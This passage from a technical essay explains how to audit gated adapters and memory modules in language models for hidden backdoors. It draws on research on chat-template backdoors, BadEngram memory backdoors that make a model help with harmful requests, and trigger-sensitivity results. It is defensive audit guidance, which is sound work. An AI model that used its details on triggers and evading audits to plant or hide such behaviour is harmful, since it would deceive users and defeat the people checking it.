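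An audit that checks only the weights can miss a backdoor in the chat template. Many models come with this small program, which turns a conversation into the token sequence the model expects. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to such templates, leaving the weights unchanged, so that a phrase in the user's message made the template insert a hidden instruction. Across 18 models, average factual accuracy fell from 90 to 15 percent when the phrase was present, with no measurable loss otherwise. Closing the medical adapter's gate would not disable this backdoor, because the template runs before the model.

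The same problem arises with gated memory. Some of the BadEngram backdoors left the memory table unchanged and altered only the weights that process what the model retrieves from it, so a check of the table alone would not have detected them. The researchers' verifier compares every file with a signed list. It accepted the clean version of a 176-billion-parameter model and rejected the backdoored one.

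A pass proves that the auditor has the files the publisher signed, but not that those files were safe when the publisher signed them. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in seven other countries, makes the same point about hashes and signatures. If the base model already contains a backdoor, the backdoor will be on both sides of every later comparison with the base, and subtracting one from the other will hide it.

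### Record where the gate opens

Next, the auditor runs the system on a wide range of medical and non-medical prompts. For each prompt, the log should contain the gate's score, whether the adapter ran, and how much it changed the hidden state.

The last measurement is necessary because the component called a gate may do little of the gating. In Hou and Wang's memory, a token first has to match phrases from the training data, and a soft gate then scales the result. When they ran the medical memory on news articles, the soft gate averaged 0.66 over all tokens and 0.69 over tokens with a match, so an auditor who logged only the soft gate could hardly tell which tokens the memory had affected.

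The medical memory changed 2.16 percent of the model's answers about news, or about 164 of 7,600. Roughly 136 changed from wrong to right and 27 from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 85.1 to 86.6 percent. Hou and Wang did not promise that the memory would have no effect outside medicine. If they had, the memory would fail the audit even though it improved accuracy. A maker with a soft gate would do better to declare a limit that an auditor can test, such as changing at most 3 percent of answers about news.

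If the medical adapter passes this step, its gate follows the declaration on inputs like those tested. The usual sampling bounds apply, so a rare input could still open the gate when it should be closed. The log also doesn't measure the quality of the adapter's medical answers.

### Force the gate closed

The auditor now sets the gate to 0 on every prompt, including medical ones, and compares the system with a separate copy of the base model. According to the declaration, the two will produce identical next-token probabilities, so the auditor should compare those instead of the final answers.

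Small rounding differences can arise when the same model runs on different hardware or software, so the auditor should first compare the base model with itself. BadEngram avoided this problem in its small test model by running everything on one processor thread. Each backdoored model produced exactly the same output scores after it was saved and reloaded.

An auditor may need a different way to turn off the component that a soft gate controls. Hou and Wang's gate cannot reach 0, but their memory adds nothing to a token if none of the positions in its table are marked as used. They prove this for an untrained memory, which has no marked positions. The same argument works after training if the auditor clears all the marks.

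A pass shows that, on the tested prompts, the product changes the base model only through the gate. If the auditor has also verified the files and read the code that runs them, the layer-by-layer argument for a closed gate extends this result to every prompt. Neither the pass nor the argument shows what the adapter does when the gate opens.

Forcing the gate closed also helps the auditor trace a bad answer to its source. Suppose the system recommends a dangerous dose. If the same prompt gives a safe answer with the gate closed, the adapter is responsible. If the dangerous answer remains, the auditor should look at the base model or the surrounding software.

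Fogel and colleagues ran this kind of test on the small BadEngram model, which has 14.2 million parameters and sorts artificial sequences into five classes. They kept the trigger in the input throughout.

| Condition | Backdoor succeeds |
|---|---|
| Backdoored model, nothing changed | 96.6% |
| Gates closed over the trigger | 0.32% |
| Retrieved values replaced with clean ones | 0.15% |
| Clean model, with the backdoored memory's outputs inserted | 96.6% |

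The second row shows that the backdoor needs the gate to be open. The last row shows that the memory's outputs are enough to produce the behavior in an otherwise clean model. This is stronger evidence than the expert-masking result for mixture-of-experts models, where 23 percent of the triggered behavior remained, but it comes from a much simpler model. The researchers did not repeat these tests on the large model.

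### Force the gate open

Auditors can set the gate to 1 on prompts where it would normally stay shut to see what happens if it opens by mistake. If the medical adapter answers a tax question correctly but adds a needless health warning, the mistake is only a nuisance. If the adapter gives wrong tax advice, the product's safety depends on the gate, and near misses deserve more testing.

Hou and Wang did something similar with a memory trained on news. On a set of legal tasks, the model scored 72.5 percent with both the soft gate and the phrase-matching working, 72.1 percent with only the phrase-matching disabled, and 71.9 percent with only the soft gate disabled, the same as the frozen model. Mistaken openings would therefore probably lower the average legal score only slightly, if at all.

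If the gate is the only thing suppressing a hidden payload, forcing the gate open also exposes the payload on every prompt, so the auditor doesn't need the trigger.

This test would probably not reveal BadEngram's payload. On the trigger's tokens, the gates averaged 0.57 in the clean model and 0.68, 0.52 and 0.55 in the three backdoored models, so the gates were not detecting the trigger. The payload depended on which stored values the trigger retrieved, and a different prompt would retrieve different values even with the gates forced open.

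A pass therefore means that the adapter is harmless on the tested prompts even when the gate makes a mistake. It does not rule out a payload with its own trigger condition. A failure doesn't prove malice, because an adapter trained only on medical questions may handle others badly. The second model in SERAC, for example, answered few near misses correctly, although nobody had designed it to fail.

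### Test near misses

The declaration names three kinds of near miss, so the auditor can write prompts that differ from a medical question in one respect:

- "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" should open the gate.
- "Can I give my dog ibuprofen with warfarin?" should not.
- "Does my insurance cover warfarin?" should not.
- "In my novel, a doctor prescribes ibuprofen with warfarin. What happens next?" should not.

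With an explicit gate, the auditor can see how close each prompt came to opening it. If a veterinary question scores 0.48, the gate technically passes the test, but the high score is a reason to try more questions like it. Testing only the outputs would not reveal this, since the adapter has no effect at 0.48.

BadEngram shows why the auditor should vary prompts in small steps. Fogel and colleagues tested altered versions of a six-token trigger on the small model, with 2,000 inputs per version in each of three training runs.

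| Version of the trigger | Backdoor succeeds |
|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 96.6% |
| Exact trigger in a different position | 93.8% to 95.1% |
| First five tokens | 79.8% |
| First four tokens | 11.7% |
| First three tokens | 6.1% |
| First two tokens | 1.0% |
| Same tokens in reverse order | 0.1% |
| No trigger | 0.1% |

The success rate jumps between four and five tokens. Trying the trigger's first five tokens would reveal the backdoor almost at once, but an auditor who tried only the reversed trigger would conclude that inputs close to the trigger have no effect.

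If 300 veterinary questions all leave the medical gate shut, the 3/n rule suggests that at most about 1 percent of similar questions would open it. The result does not cover kinds of near miss that neither the maker nor the auditor thought of, such as questions in another language.

### Search for a second condition

The hardest misbehavior to find is triggered by a second condition that applies only when the gate is already open. Suppose the medical adapter gives sound advice unless a prompt mentions a particular drug company, in which case it leaves out the side effects of that company's products. The gate opens on these questions as declared, so the log looks normal. Closing the gate would remove the behavior, but the auditor would have to test a prompt that names the company to discover it.

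The four-condition design tests such a feature by comparing a clean model with an altered one, each with and without the suspected trigger. Fogel and colleagues used it in their chat-template study and again in BadEngram. The table gives results for the large BadEngram model, whose backdoor was meant to make it help with harmful requests. The first three rows show how often it gave real help, and the last shows how often it answered ordinary factual questions correctly.

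| Test | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger | Altered, no trigger | Altered, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, 115 harmful requests | 1.7% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 47.8% |
| HarmBench, a different trigger | 2.6% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench, 50 harmful requests | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| SQuAD, 100 ordinary questions | 87% | 90% | 84% | 89% |

The clean model shows how much of the change comes from adding any odd phrase to a prompt. Subtracting that leaves the change due to the alteration. For the first row, it is

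**(47.8 − 0.9) − (3.5 − 1.7) = 45.1 percentage points**

The result also depends on what counts as the payload. On AdvBench, counting answers that agreed to help but contained nothing useful would have raised the rate from 64 to 84 percent.

For the medical adapter, the base model takes the place of the clean one. The adapter is supposed to change medical answers, so simply comparing it with the base would show differences everywhere. The four-condition design cancels any change that is the same with and without the company's name, which leaves the effect of the name on the adapter.

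The last row of the table is a check on side effects. Without the trigger, the altered model scored 84 percent on ordinary questions and the clean one 87. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

**√(0.87 × 0.13 / 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 100) ≈ 0.05**

or 5 percentage points. A gap of 3 points is well within chance. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 7, so the test cannot rule out serious damage either. About 1,100 questions per condition would be needed for a 3-point gap to equal two standard errors. Because both models answered the same questions, counting the individual answers that changed could give a more precise result, but the study reports only the totals.

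An auditor of the medical adapter does not know which feature to test and has to work through a list. Plausible features include drug companies, patients' nationalities, dates, answer formats, and any formats or instructions in the declared training data. Testing 50 features on 200 medical questions takes 400 answers without any feature and 20,000 with one, half from each model. At the usual 5 percent significance level, two or three harmless features would look suspicious by chance, so the auditor should repeat any positive result on new questions.

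This search is still much smaller than it would be without a declaration. If the earlier steps have passed, the auditor can concentrate on medical questions and the adapter's own weights. The methods for reading activations and weights can suggest features to try, though their suggestions are sometimes wrong.

A pass means that none of the listed features changed the adapter's behavior by more than the test could detect. With 200 questions and a harmful-answer rate near 5 percent in all four conditions, the standard error of the remaining change is about 3 points, so an effect of 5 points could easily go undetected. The test also doesn't cover combinations of features or features that are not on the list, which would almost certainly include a secret phrase chosen at random.

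### Why an implicit gate allows fewer steps

If the company had instead fine-tuned all the base model's weights on medical questions and declared the same scope, the auditor would have much less to work with.

| Step | Explicit gate | Implicit gate |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the base | Compare files | Compare files, if the maker names the base |
| Record where it opens | Read the gate's value | Infer it from changes in outputs or activations |
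| Force it closed | Set the gate to 0 | No switch |
| Force it open | Set the gate to 1 | No switch |
| Test near misses | Read the gate's value and the outputs | Compare outputs or activations |
| Search for a second condition | Concentrate on the adapter and the inputs that open it | Search all changed weights and all kinds of input |

Restoring the base model's weights removes the entire modification, so the auditor would only be testing the base model and would learn nothing about the product.

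A maker can also help an auditor by declaring which neurons carry a modification. In one of the edits that Zeng and colleagues studied, the hidden behavior depended on seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. An auditor could set the declared neurons' outputs to 0 and treat them much like an explicit gate, but would still have to check that the maker had named all of them.

### Guidance on provenance and disclosure

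Official guidance covers the first step of this audit much better than the others. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the parts of an AI system. These elements include a hash of each model, the model it came from, its training methods, its known limitations and its intended use. There is no separate entry for a gate or the inputs that open it. The maker of the medical adapter could put this information in the model description or a linked declaration, but a supplier could complete the inventory without mentioning a gate.

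The joint guidance from New Zealand and its partners recommends that organizations keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved, and test each new version before use. It also warns that a comparison is invalid if someone has tampered with the reference data. A revision announced in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) added advice on testing whether models behave as expected. Ordinary performance tests help find accidental damage but are unlikely to contain a rare trigger.

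Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft recommend that model hubs and vendors compare each model with a declared base, and show its origin and audit status before anyone downloads it. They advise customers to ask vendors for the name of the base, a list of modifications and the evidence from any audit. They also advise vendors to state that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behavior.

A buyer of the medical adapter would learn very little from an "audited" label, so a useful record would list the steps completed, the number and kind of prompts used in each, and the features tested for a second condition. It would also identify the exact combination of base model, adapter, gate, chat template and software, because parts that seem harmless separately can be harmful together. When Fogel and colleagues combined BadEngram's altered memory table with clean processing weights, the backdoor succeeded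 0.85 percent of the time. It succeeded 0.10 percent of the time with a clean table and altered processing weights, and 96.6 percent of the time with both altered.
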